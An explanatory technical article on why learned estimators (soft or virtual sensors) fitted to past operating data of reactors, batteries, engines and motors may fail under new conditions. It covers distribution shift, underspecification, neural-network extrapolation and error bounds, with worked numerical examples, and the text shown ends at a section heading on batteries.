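# Whether learned estimators trained on past operating cycles hold up in new operating conditions

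## What is a learned estimator, and what does a record of past cycles contain?

A learned estimator is a model, fitted to recorded data, that outputs a value for a quantity nobody measures directly or can measure yet. Engineers use such models to estimate the temperature inside a battery cell or the number of flights an aircraft engine has left. Process engineers usually call them soft sensors, and people in other fields call them virtual sensors. The data come from past operation, but the equipment may soon run under different conditions, such as a colder winter or a new type of fuel. Whether the estimates stay accurate then depends first of all on what the recordings contain, which is usually less than their size suggests.

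### The basic terms

The quantity the estimator reports is its target. The measurements it works from (currents, pressures, speeds, valve positions) are its inputs. A cycle is one complete run of the equipment. An operating condition is the combination of load, speed, temperature, control settings, age and surroundings under which the equipment runs at a given moment, and the operating envelope is the full set of such conditions in which the equipment is permitted to run. (A written description of the conditions under which the learned component itself has to work goes by the name of operational design domain, or ODD.)

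| Setting | Target | One cycle | Operating condition | Operating envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | How close the hottest fuel rod comes to its heat limit | The period between two refuellings | Power, coolant flow, control-rod positions, age of the fuel | Everything inside the plant's licensed limits |
| Battery charging | Temperature at the core of the cell | One charge and discharge | Current, outside temperature, cooling, charge at the start | The currents and temperatures the maker allows |
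| Flight | Flights left before the engine must come out of service | One flight | Altitude, speed, throttle, air temperature, wear | The altitudes, speeds and temperatures for which the engine has approval |
| Vehicle drive cycle | Temperature of the magnets in the motor | One drive, or one standard speed profile | Motor speed, current, voltage, coolant temperature | All permitted speeds, loads and coolant temperatures |

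The training distribution is how often each combination of conditions occurs in the data used to fit the estimator. A reactor that runs at constant output contributes mostly full-power rows. *KAN-Therm* (2025), which describes an estimator of battery cell core temperature, shows its training distribution directly in a histogram of the training data by current and temperature. Those data include a standard city-driving profile, with a different profile kept for validation and a third for testing.

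A record of past flights can contain many more long flights than short ones. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) takes its flight conditions from the onboard recordings of one commercial jet. Those recordings include 185 flights of more than five hours, 149 of three to five hours, and only 18 of one to three hours. An estimator trained on these recordings for a short-haul fleet would have to learn about short flights from those 18.

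### Why estimate, and which errors are unsafe

Sometimes no practical sensor exists. The motor of an electric car, for example, has permanent magnets in its rotor, and overheating can demagnetise them irreversibly. Measuring their temperature directly means getting a signal off a spinning shaft, and *Data-Driven Permanent Magnet Temperature Estimation in Synchronous Motors with Supervised Machine Learning* (Kirchgässner, Wallscheid and Böcker, 2020) reports that neither infrared sensing nor thermocouples with slip rings have reached series production. The alternative is to estimate the temperature from current, voltage, speed and coolant temperature, which the car already measures. An estimate that is too high makes the controller cut power unnecessarily, and the driver loses some acceleration. It is worse for the estimate to be too low, because the controller then keeps driving a motor that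 is already too hot, so Kirchgässner's group tried giving hot samples more weight in training.

In batteries, the dangerous direction of error can change with how the battery is being used. *MUVIS* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test problems for virtual sensors, treats state of charge (the share of a battery's capacity still available) as the typical example of a quantity that engineers can only infer. If the estimated state of charge is too low during charging, the battery may be overcharged unless a separate voltage limit prevents it. An estimate that is too high is the dangerous error on the road, because it lets the driver run the cells down further than intended. For core temperature, the unsafe error is always an estimate that is too low, especially during fast charging.

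For an aircraft engine, the estimator predicts a future quantity, remaining useful life (RUL), which is the time or number of cycles left before the operator must take a component out of service. *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026), a benchmark for engine-life estimators, describes maintenance planning as dependent on RUL. The unsafe error is overestimating RUL, because the engine then keeps flying past the point where a mechanic should have opened it.

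Reactor operators also need estimates before a fuel cycle begins. In a boiling-water reactor, where the coolant boils inside the core, a cycle typically lasts two years. *Powering our nuclear fleet with artificial intelligence* (Gruenwald, Nistor and Tusar, 2022) puts the fuel for one such cycle at up to $100 million and the planning at about a year. (Two of the three authors hold senior posts at Blue Wave AI Labs, which sells such estimators to utilities.) If the planners load too little fuel, the core can run short and output tails off before the cycle ends (Gruenwald and Xu, 2024, *Predicting BWR Criticality with Data-Driven Machine Learning Model*). The planners also need to know how close the hottest rods will come to their heat limits, which the detectors inside the core cannot measure before the fuel is loaded. If an estimate puts the rods further from the limit than they will be,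 the core will have too little margin. The monitoring system should catch this once the reactor is running, so the error tends to lead to a forced power reduction, which is expensive. The opposite error leads the plant to buy fuel it does not need.

Other targets can be measured, but only slowly. *Towards the Automation of a Chemical Sulphonation Process with Machine Learning* (2020) mentions a process in which the laboratory measures average particle size about once a day, which is far too seldom to control the process. Some estimators duplicate an existing sensor, so that a disagreement between the two reveals a fault. In 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, Blue Wave's software flagged several sensors at the Limerick nuclear plant as out of calibration. The plant took them offline, and its next calibration confirmed that their readings had been wrong.

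The reasons for wanting an estimator are often also reasons why data for building one are scarce. *Multi-task and few-shot learning in virtual flow metering* (2023) points out that soft sensors in general are most valuable where information is poorest, which is where one would expect methods that learn from data to do badly. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey, ranks the shortage of labelled data (rows whose true target value is known) as the main obstacle.

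### Why the record is narrow

Operators sensibly keep equipment well inside its limits. *The OAPS solution* (2026), which concerns pressurised-water reactors (the type whose coolant stays liquid), notes that a plant at constant output stays around the same operating point. When the plant starts to follow demand on the grid, the coolant temperature changes, and so does the way power spreads along the height of the core. A plant that has run steadily for ten years has therefore recorded very little about following demand. Boiling-water reactor designers also build in margin so that operators do not have to work close to the heat limits. This leaves few rows of data from near those limits, where a wrong estimate would matter most.

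The engine data have a similar gap for a different reason. The simulator Arias Chao's team used works from sea level upwards, but they kept only the parts of each flight above 10,000 feet, so the data don't include take-off or landing.

Controllers narrow the record further by making inputs move together. To keep a pressurised-water reactor within its limits, the control system can move the control rods, which act fast but distort the power distribution, or change the amount of boron in the coolant, which acts slowly and barely disturbs it. The controller chooses the mix of the two by rule, so the record contains few combinations other than those the rule produces. Boiling-water reactors are constrained even more directly. *Integrating core physics and machine learning for improved parameter prediction* (Oktavian, Nistor and colleagues, 2024) explains that the effects of control rods, coolant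 flow, physical feedback and fuel depletion must cancel for the reactor to hold steady, so rods and flow have to compensate as the fuel burns down. Even if each input covers a wide range over two years, the record can contain almost no rows in which one input changed while the others stayed constant.

Maintenance also limits what the record contains. An estimator of remaining life needs data from components that reach the end of their lives, but a well-run operator rarely lets that happen. Arias Chao and his co-workers note that monitoring data are often abundant while the failure times are missing, because failures are rare and preventive maintenance is heavy. They simulated the failures instead. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration And Virtual Calibration In Boiling Water Reactors* (2025) lists premature replacement among the problems with the neutron detectors in the core, which happens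 because plants judge the detectors' end of life inaccurately. When a detector is replaced early, there is no record of how its readings would have deteriorated.

#### Rows and independent cycles

The number of rows in a record can overstate how much independent information it contains. The motor data of Kirchgässner and colleagues has about a million samples, taken twice a second over 139 hours, and Kirchgässner, Wallscheid and Böcker (2021), *Thermal Neural Networks*, uses a later version that covers 185 hours. All of it comes from one motor on one test bench. The magnets' temperature hardly changes in half a second, so each row is close to a copy of the one before. *Data-Driven Thermal Modelling for Anomaly Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2022) is a more extreme case, with about 100,000 data points from a single simulated day.

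A two-year reactor fuel cycle yields hundreds of daily snapshots of the core, but Gruenwald and colleagues observe that the cycle can in one respect count as a single data point, because every snapshot describes the same designed core. Most of the boiling-water reactors they discuss had six to eight cycles of data. Pooling data across reactors brings the total to tens of thousands of rows and also adds independent cores, provided the reactors behave alike.

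The number of independent examples in a record depends on what the estimator will be used on next. One of the engine sets has 6.5 million rows from nine engines, which made 648 flights in total by Cheng and Miao's count. For the next flight of an engine already in the set, 648 is a fair count of the examples. For an engine outside the set, the relevant number is nine, or six without the three engines reserved for testing. For a different airline with different routes, it is arguably one, because every flight profile comes from the same aircraft.

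#### Targets that are themselves calculations

The recorded target is sometimes the output of another calculation rather than a measurement. *A Methodology for Thermal Limit Bias Predictability through Artificial Intelligence* (Tunga, Mueterthies and Nistor, 2026) uses as targets heat-limit values that the plant's core monitoring system computes with the help of detector readings. Oktavian and colleagues trained their model to correct a fast simulation of the core, which took three minutes per run on one processor, towards a more exact one that took six hours on 176 processors. The temperatures in *KAN-Therm* come from a thermal model of a cell. In all these cases, a small error means that the estimator agrees closely with another calculation. If that calculation is wrong somewhere in the envelope, the estimator will learn the mistake and the usual accuracy figures will not show it.

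Labelling engine life also involves a choice. Early in an engine's life there is little wear to detect, so researchers often cap the number of remaining flights used as the target. In Cheng and Miao's main setting, the cap for the nine-engine set is 34 flights, so an engine with 60 flights left is labelled 34, and an estimator that outputs 34 is scored as fully correct. The cap is a sensible way to concentrate training on the late stage, but it makes the reported accuracy for healthy engines depend partly on the labelling rule.

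When real sensors are calibrated infrequently, the record contains stretches of inaccurate readings, and the file may not mark where they begin.

### New data and new conditions

Engineers normally judge an estimator on data that were not used to fit it. Those data may come from conditions the record already covers, such as another hour of the same drive or another steady week at full power, or from conditions that appear nowhere in the record. Good accuracy in the covered conditions is necessary, but it is weak evidence of accuracy in new ones.

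Wu and Conti (2026), in *Application of Feedforward Neural Networks for Virtual Sensor Implementation in Nuclear Reactors*, trained separate networks to reproduce individual sensors on a small research reactor in São Paulo. They trained the networks on random samples from one 64-hour cycle and checked them on the remaining rows of that cycle. Then they applied the networks to five other cycles, which included emergency shutdowns, a loss of cooling flow and a routine of eight-hour days. One temperature network had average errors of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent on the original cycle and 0.3 to 0.6 per cent on the others. The errors of a network for a radiation sensor rose from about 4 to 6 per cent to at least 186 per cent. Percentage errors become very large when the true reading is close to zero, so the size of that increase may overstate the failure, but the network also failed to follow the shape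 of the signal. A power network showed a persistent offset because somebody had changed the sensor's scale between cycles.

Testing the networks on the rows left over from the training cycle did not show which one would fail, because those rows came from the same 64 hours as the training data.

A new cycle does not guarantee new conditions. If the plant loads the same kind of fuel and follows the same routine, the next cycle may closely resemble the last, and an estimator can perform well on it without being tested on anything unfamiliar. Gruenwald and colleagues say a model generalises when it continues to perform well in new situations, such as new fuel cycles. How strongly a result on a new cycle supports that claim depends on how different the cycle was. Oktavian's group is careful to claim accuracy only for the normal variations in rod pattern and coolant flow on which they trained and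 tested.

*AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2024) reports reliable estimates of detector readings from four fuel cycles of plant data, but notes that a new fuel design or a different way of controlling reactivity could change a cycle's data distribution substantially. More data from the same four cycles would not help with a new fuel design, because none of those cycles contains it.

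## Why does a small error on past cycles not carry over to new conditions?

An error figure is an average over the rows used to compute it. When those rows come from past cycles, conditions that were common dominate the average, and conditions that never occurred do not affect it. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) give a formal bound in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the Swiss avionics software company Daedalean. The average error in operation stays below the average error measured in development plus a margin that shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The bound holds only if the development data and the data met in service are independent random draws from the same, correctly identified operating space. They warn that even then, the estimator can do badly in one region of that space despite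 a good overall average.

An invented motor shows what happens when that condition fails. At load x, where x = 1 is full load, the motor runs 100x² kelvin hotter than its coolant. For years it has run at loads spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.7. An engineer fits a straight line to this record by least squares and gets 110x − 29.5. The line's root-mean-square error on the record is about 0.7 K, and its largest error is 1.5 K, at the two ends of the load range. The plant then starts running the motor at full load, where the true rise is 100 K but the line predicts 80.5 K, which is 19.5 K too low.

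The error (true rise minus estimate) is 100(x − 0.55)² − 0.75, so beyond the record it grows roughly with the square of the distance from the middle of the record. It is 5.5 K at a load of 0.8 and 11.5 K at 0.9. An engineer could notice that the line's estimates are too low at both ends of the record and too high in the middle, and conclude that the true relation bends, but the recorded rows don't show how far the bend continues past 0.7.

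### What can change

Write x for all the inputs together and y for the target. The joint distribution, which gives how often each combination of inputs and target occurs, always splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The factor p(x) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, and p(y|x) is the distribution of target values for given inputs. Either factor can change.

In a covariate shift, only the input distribution p(x) changes. The motor at full load is an example, because the physics is the same and only the load is new. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, argue that most situations where a model must be carried over to new data are covariate shifts. That is doubtful for machinery, because wear can also change how the output depends on the input.

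A changed relation, often called concept shift, is a change in p(y|x). Suppose deposits narrow the motor's cooling channel, so that the rise becomes 120x². At a load of 0.6, well within the recorded range, the motor now runs 43.2 K above its coolant instead of 36 K. The line still predicts 36.5 K. That error of 6.7 K is ten times the usual one, even though every input resembles those in the record. The rescaled power sensor on the São Paulo research reactor was a simple case of concept shift.

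Relations often change because of a variable that nobody recorded. Call it h. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, h) · p(h|x), summed over the values of h,

and p(y|x) changes whenever the mix of h changes, even if the physics in p(y|x, h) stays exactly as it was. The deposits are such a variable. If coolant flow had been among the inputs, the narrowed channel would have shown up as an unfamiliar flow reading, which is a covariate shift. Whether an event counts as one or the other therefore depends partly on which sensors the engineer chose to include. Ageing is the commonest hidden variable, and an awkward one because it moves in one direction: a record of a motor's first three years contains no old motor. A redesigned part gives h a value that has never occurred at all.

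A new combination of familiar input values, whether of two inputs or five, is also a covariate shift. It is easy to miss because each input stays within its recorded range, so checking each one against its own minimum and maximum will not detect it.

### Models that agree on the past and disagree afterwards

Give the motor a coolant pump, and let z be the pump's speed as a share of its maximum. The old controller always set the pump speed equal to the load, so z = x in every row. The engineer adds z as a second input. Now every model of the form

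a·x + (110 − a)·z − 29.5

produces the same estimates on the record, whatever the value of a. A new controller then slows the pump to save electricity, and runs it at 0.4 while the load is 0.7. Both values are familiar.

| Model | Error on the record | Estimate at load 0.7, pump 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Load only: 110x − 29.5 | 0.7 K | 47.5 K |
| Half and half: 55x + 55z − 29.5 | 0.7 K | 31.0 K |
| Pump only: 110z − 29.5 | 0.7 K | 14.5 K |
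| Load heats, pump cools: 150x − 40z − 29.5 | 0.7 K | 59.5 K |

At this load, the temperature rise was 49 K with the pump at 0.7. Slowing the coolant will not make the motor cooler, so the pump-only model's estimate is at least 34.5 K too low. The model predicts a hotter motor when the pump runs faster, as was the case in the record. Ten more years of data from the old controller would not distinguish between the four models.

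The fitting software determines which model the engineer gets. A routine that penalizes large coefficients produces the half-and-half version, for reasons unrelated to motors. An engineer who knows what pumps do would reject any model in which z has a positive coefficient, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. Boiling-water reactor records pose the same problem because rods and flow move together in them.

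This problem is usually called underspecification, a name that comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper's simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the time D for which a patient stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, case numbers grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine that difference but not the individual values of β and D. Different pairs of values fit the early cases identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting routine returned depended on its starting value for D.

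Their genetic example resembles that of the motor and its pump, because many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can stand in for another. The team used the records of mostly British volunteers to build 1,000 linear predictors of pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of stand-ins. The predictors performed about equally on other British volunteers. Their performance varied much more on non-British volunteers, and a predictor's rank in one group was a poor guide to its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.135).

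Neural networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start training show the same behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier this way. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the effect depends on the kind of shift. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. A new camera type is roughly equivalent to a new sensor model for an industrial estimator. These models worked on images and genetic data, so the size of the spread may be different for a motor or a reactor.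 However, the cause, inputs that moved together in the past, is if anything more common in equipment under automatic control.

Cima and colleagues repeat a folk story about a tank detector that had learned to tell the time of day instead of detecting tanks. They attribute this to the training photographs, which did not include scenes both with and without a tank at every time of day, as a detector meant to work at any hour would need.

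The straight-line model of the motor fails in a different way, which comparing several models would not catch. Each refit of a straight line to the record gives the same line, so ten refits would all predict almost exactly 80.5 K at full load, and all would be wrong by the same amount. Disagreement between equally good models is evidence that the data do not settle the prediction, but agreement may only mean that the models have the same error.

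### How neural networks continue beyond their data

A neural network can easily fit the curve 100x² between 0.4 and 0.7. What it does past 0.7 depends on how the network is built and trained. Work from 1992 found that simple networks failed to continue plain polynomials beyond the training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, explained why for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Such a unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. The output of a network of these units is therefore made of straight pieces joined together, and beyond the outermost join, the last piece continues in a straight line.

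That alone implies only that the output eventually becomes straight. Xu and colleagues proved that, in two-layer networks, the slope of the output along any direction from the origin settles to a constant, and the remaining deviation shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps, but their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths showed the same pattern, starting almost immediately outside the training data. The networks therefore failed to continue quadratics, cosines and square roots.

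The theorem does not determine which slope the network converges to. If the network continued from a load of 0.7 at the slope of the motor's curve there, 140 K per unit load, it would predict 49 + 0.3 × 140 = 91 K at full load. That is 9 K too low, even though the network's error on the record could be practically zero.

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, show that networks with one input and the older S-shaped units (tanh and sigmoid) approach a constant output as the input moves away from the training interval. The proof covers only inputs far outside that interval, although their summary places the effect at the border of the training data. How soon the output flattens depends on the trained weights. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that the predictions of deep networks often drift towards a constant as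 inputs get less familiar, and that this constant is often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For squared error, that guess is the average target in the training data.

This tendency is not easy to reconcile with ever-rising straight lines, but it is an observed pattern with exceptions, while the straight lines come from a theorem about a particular idealised network. Networks of smooth units closely related to ReLUs don't necessarily follow the theorem either. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network of GELU units and found that its output diverged on both sides, although a single GELU flattens on one side and keeps rising on the other. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds an exception for ReLU networks too, which extrapolate quadratically instead of linearly at points close to the origin.

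The simplest versions of these patterns give very different estimates when applied to the motor. The figures come from arithmetic on idealised curves, not from trained networks.

| How the estimate continues past a load of 0.7 | Estimate at full load | True rise minus estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on, at the curve's slope at 0.7 | 91 K | 9 K |
| Along the line fitted to the whole record | 80.5 K | 19.5 K |
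| Level, at the last recorded value | 49 K | 51 K |
| Back to the average of the record | 31 K | 69 K |

All four continuations are too low because none of them follows the true curve's upward bend. For a motor, underestimating is the dangerous direction of error.

Extrapolation can succeed when the form of the model matches the true relation. If the engineer supplied x² as the input instead of x, the relation would be a straight line and least squares would give exactly 100 K at full load. Xu and colleagues found that networks likewise continued a curve well when their units resembled it. But even then, depth mattered. With units that square their input, a two-layer network continued a quadratic correctly and a four-layer network did not. Dakhmouche and Gorji tried mixing sub-networks of different depths, which cut the error outside the training range from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic but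 raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh curve.

Even when the true relation is linear, a learned estimator can be wrong outside its training data. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks learned a linear relation correctly everywhere if the training data extended in every direction around the origin. Errors outside the data were much larger when one input was constant in training, or when several inputs took values of only one sign. They connect this with misleading correlations in general. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data lacks some combinations of animal and background, so the condition for correct extrapolation no longer holds. The pump data also fails this condition because the pump always matched the load, so the data varied in only one direction.

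### Inside or outside the data?

The usual candidate for a boundary between trustworthy and doubtful estimates is the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the data points and every straight line between any two of them. An estimate inside the hull counts as interpolation and one outside it as extrapolation. For the motor with one input, the hull is the interval from 0.4 to 0.7. With the pump added as a second input, all recorded points lie on a diagonal segment, which is the hull. The new controller's setting of load 0.7 and pump 0.4 lies off that segment, so it counts as extrapolation even though it passes the range checks.

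With many inputs, checking whether a new row falls inside the hull of the past data stops being useful, because even a row recorded under the old conditions usually falls outside. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) builds on a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. A new point from the same ball will almost certainly fall outside the hull of the old ones unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. As a rough guide, that means 50 points for 20 inputs, 670,000 for 50 inputs and 10 trillion for 100. The appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that in many dimensions nearly all the volume lies close to the surface.

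Here d is the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data, so an input that is an exact linear combination of others doesn't add to d, but one with a curved relation to them does. Balestriero and colleagues generated data that depended on a single underlying number but curved through many dimensions, and the number of points needed still grew exponentially with d.

They also tested images, both as raw pixels and as the internal features of a trained network. With 30 of the network's 512 features, 14 per cent of test images in one collection fell inside the hull of the training images, compared with 1 per cent or fewer in each of the other two. Image classifiers still perform well on such test images, so an estimate can be good even when its input lies outside the hull.

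Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into the few dimensions it occupied, and most test points in that smaller space lay inside the hull. He still largely agrees with Balestriero's group on the practical question, because whether a point lay inside the hull did not seem to be the criterion that mattered.

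An estimate can also be poor inside the hull. Suppose the motor had run only at loads of 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.9 to 1.0. A load of 0.6 is in the middle of the hull but far from any data, and the best straight line through that record would be 12 K too high there. The error depends on how far the new condition lies from actual rows and how much the target can change over that distance, so any useful limit on the error has to include both.

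### What would bound the error

#### Comparing old and new inputs

The best-known bound comes from Shai Ben-David and co-workers, and Redko and colleagues give its standard form, from 2010. It applies to models that sort cases into two classes, where the error is the share of cases sorted wrongly:

error in new conditions ≤ error on the record + ½ · divergence + sampling term + λ

The error on the record is the error measured on past cycles, or strictly, what that measurement would be with unlimited data. The divergence compares how often two models of the type in use disagree on the recorded inputs with how often they disagree on the new ones. It is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all possible pairs of models. It therefore measures the danger of underspecification directly, since a large value means that some pair of models could agree on the recorded inputs but disagree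 on the new ones. An engineer can estimate the divergence from inputs alone, without true target values for the new conditions. The sampling term accounts for estimating it from a limited number of rows. This term shrinks as independent rows accumulate and grows with the flexibility of the type of model.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on the record and in the new conditions. If the relation between inputs and target has changed, there may be no single model that does well on both, in which case λ is large. λ depends on the true target values in the new conditions, which the engineer does not have.

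Most learned estimators output a number instead of a class. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) extended the approach to other measures of error by introducing discrepancy distance. For numerical estimates, this distance is how much the average disagreement between two models differs between the old and new inputs, taken for the pair of models of the type in use that makes this difference largest. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) notes that discrepancy coincides with the earlier divergence when the error is a count of mistakes.

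For absolute error, the regression bound can be proved in three steps. The reference model is the one with the smallest combined error on the past cycles and in the new conditions.

1. In the new conditions, the fitted model's error is at most its average disagreement with the reference model plus the reference model's own error.
2. That disagreement is at most the disagreement between the same two models on the record, plus the discrepancy.
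3. On the record, two models can disagree by at most the sum of their errors there.

Adding these up gives

error in new conditions ≤ error on the record + discrepancy + λ,

where λ is again the reference model's error on the record plus its error in the new conditions. (With finite data there is a sampling term here as well.)

For the motor at full load, the bound can be calculated over all straight lines with slopes between 0 and 200 K per unit load. The fitted line's average absolute error on the record is 0.6 K. Two of these lines can differ in slope by up to 200 K per unit load, and full load is 0.45 from the average recorded load, so the discrepancy is 90 K. The best single line passes through the true value at full load and misses the record by 3.3 K on average, so λ is 3.3 K. These three terms add up to a bound of about 94 K, whereas the actual error is 19.5 K. The bound is correct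 but nearly useless, because the discrepancy allows for the worst pair of lines, and most of the lines fit the record badly.

Comparing only models close to the best one would give a smaller discrepancy, but *Best-Effort Adaptation* notes that such local discrepancies can't be estimated in the usual setting, where there are no target values from the new conditions. The classification bound can also be uninformative. If some pair of models never disagrees on the past cycles but always disagrees in the new conditions, half the divergence equals 1, and the bound allows the estimator to be wrong every time.

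In both versions, λ cannot be determined from the record. The motor's value of 3.3 K could be calculated only because the example came with its formula, whereas a real record ends at 0.7. Assuming a pure covariate shift does not always solve this problem, and Redko and colleagues list several proofs that learning for new conditions can be impossible even under that assumption. Measured target values from the new conditions do help. With enough of them, one can fit to those rows alone, and the corresponding bound no longer includes the divergence.

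#### Reweighting the record

Importance weighting tries to make the record resemble the new conditions. Each row gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_record(x),

so that a row counts three times if its inputs are three times as common in the new conditions as in the record. The weighted average error on the record then equals, in expectation, the error in the new conditions. Two things must hold. The relation p(y|x) must not have changed, and every combination of inputs that occurs in the new conditions must have had some chance of occurring in the record.

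Suppose the motor's new loads are uniform between 0.65 and 0.75. Rows with loads from 0.65 to 0.70, a sixth of the record, each get a weight of 3, and all rows below 0.65 get zero. The record has no rows for loads from 0.70 to 0.75, which make up half of the new operation. The weighted error is 0.9 K, which is right for the half with data. The line's error is 2.4 K on the half without data and 1.8 K over the whole new range.

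Averaging the weights would reveal the gap in this case. The average is 1 if the record covers the new conditions, but here it is 0.5. Many programs rescale the weights to average 1, which hides the gap. In practice the engineer also has to estimate p_new from data or from a plan of future operation, and either can be wrong.

Even where the record does cover the new conditions, reweighting uses up data. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

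(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is the number of equally weighted rows that would give roughly the same precision. For the motor it is a sixth of the original number, so 6,000 rows do the work of 1,000. If a few rare rows carry large weights, the effective number can be tiny. A short-haul airline that reweighted the commercial jet's recordings would be left with the few short flights in them. Since the formula treats rows as independent, half-second samples from one test bench are worth less than it suggests.

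An engineer who knows what the new inputs will be can compare them with the recorded inputs to see whether the record covers them. The record can't show whether p(y|x), the relation between inputs and target, has stayed the same, because every recorded target value comes from the old relation. Prediction intervals calculated from past errors similarly rely on the assumption that new errors will resemble past ones.

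#### Limiting how fast the target can change

A physical limit on the slope gives a different kind of bound, which holds even where there are no data. Suppose an engineer can justify assuming that the motor's temperature rise never falls as load increases, and never grows faster than 200 K per unit load. The recorded rise is 49 K at a load of 0.7. Full load is 0.3 higher, so the true rise there must lie between 49 K and 49 + 0.3 × 200 = 109 K. The line's estimate is 80.5 K, so its error (true rise minus estimate) must lie between −31.5 K and +28.5 K, as the actual error of 19.5 K does.

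The width of that range is the permitted spread of slopes multiplied by the distance to the nearest data, so it is only 10 K at a load of 0.75 but 60 K at full load. A 60 K range is too wide for controlling a motor, but it at least shows that the engineer should not rely on the 0.7 K figure.

More physical knowledge narrows the range of possible error. Heating from electrical resistance grows with the square of the current, so an engineer may be able to argue that the slope never decreases as load rises. At 0.7 the slope is already 140 K per unit load. The true rise at full load is then at least 49 + 0.3 × 140 = 91 K, and the error lies between +10.5 K and +28.5 K. The engineer can therefore conclude, without any measurement above 0.7, that the line's estimate at full load is dangerously low.

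The bound also holds only if the value at the edge of the record is reliable and the relation stays the same. With the deposits in the cooling channel, the true rise at full load would be 120 K, so the limit of 109 K would be wrong.

The slope limit has to come from physics or from separate tests. Someone who took it from the record would find slopes between 80 and 140 K per unit load and conclude that the rise at full load is between 73 and 91 K, but the true value is 100 K. Dakhmouche and Gorji state that, in general, infinitely many relations could be true outside the region of the data. For example, a motor whose coolant begins to boil at a load of 0.8 could produce exactly the same record up to 0.7 as one whose coolant never boils.

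A measurement near the new operating condition reduces uncertainty more than a long record far from it. If the engineer could run the motor briefly at a load of 0.9 and measure the true rise of 81 K, the slope limit of 200 would put the rise at full load between 81 and 101 K, a range of 20 K instead of 60 K. Another million rows of data at loads between 0.4 and 0.7 would leave the range at 60 K.

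## How much accuracy is lost when real equipment meets new conditions?

On the research reactor in São Paulo, one network stayed accurate on new cycles while another failed. Measurements on other equipment vary about as much. To measure the loss, an engineer has to compare a fitted estimator's error in conditions like those in its training data with its error in new conditions, using the same unit and no retraining in between. Many published studies give only the error in new conditions. Most also report averages of absolute or squared errors, which don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, so a reader can't tell whether the errors were unsafe.

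### A second machine of the same type

A hydroelectric generator has to keep its rotor below a temperature limit. Because the rotor spins, the generator's operators have much the same measuring problem as electric car makers. *Modular Foundation Models for Time-Series Perception in Digital Twins* (Pham, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, describes a virtual sensor fitted to data from one turbine-generator. The sensor estimates the temperature and gives a range that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. On the machine that supplied the training data, the range contained the measured temperature 93.5 per cent of the time.

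Pham and colleagues then applied the sensor, unchanged, to another turbine-generator. Its estimated ranges widened, as was appropriate, but contained the measured temperature only 65 per cent of the time, down from 93.5 per cent. They attribute the drop to differences between machines of identical design and between their measuring systems. The estimates still followed the general course of the temperature.

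The sensor tended to read too high, mostly when the rotor was coolest. This is the safer error for a rotor, and Pham and colleagues argue that an early warning of overheating is better than a late one. But overheating happens when the rotor is hottest, and a coverage figure for all readings doesn't show how the sensor performs at those temperatures. The sensor may also have read high only because of which machine it was trained on. If the error comes from a fixed difference between the two machines, a sensor trained on the second and applied to the first would tend to read too low.

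Results from one pair of machines can't show how large the loss usually is. *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Large Time Series Models* (2024), a study of forecasting for wind turbines, used a better design. It fitted models to a single turbine and tested them on the whole wind farm, and did this three times, each with a different source turbine.

Some models stay accurate on machines they weren't trained on. *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Data Quality Control in Wind Turbines* (2026) applied seven classifiers, without retraining, to vibration data from other turbines and wind farms, and all seven were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But these models only sort recordings by quality, which is easier than estimating a temperature. A small offset between two turbines can change the result only for borderline recordings, whereas the same kind of offset would shift every temperature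 estimate.

A large car dataset can give a misleading impression of how much is known about a second vehicle. *A Scalable Multi-Task Model for Virtual Sensors* (2026), which comes largely from Volkswagen, describes a single model that estimates 16 quantities, including temperatures, torques and voltages in the electric drive. The data contain about 18 billion values, from 1,713 signals recorded at some 10 million moments. They all come from one Audi e-tron, driven for 287 hours over 17,500 kilometres.

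### Batteries

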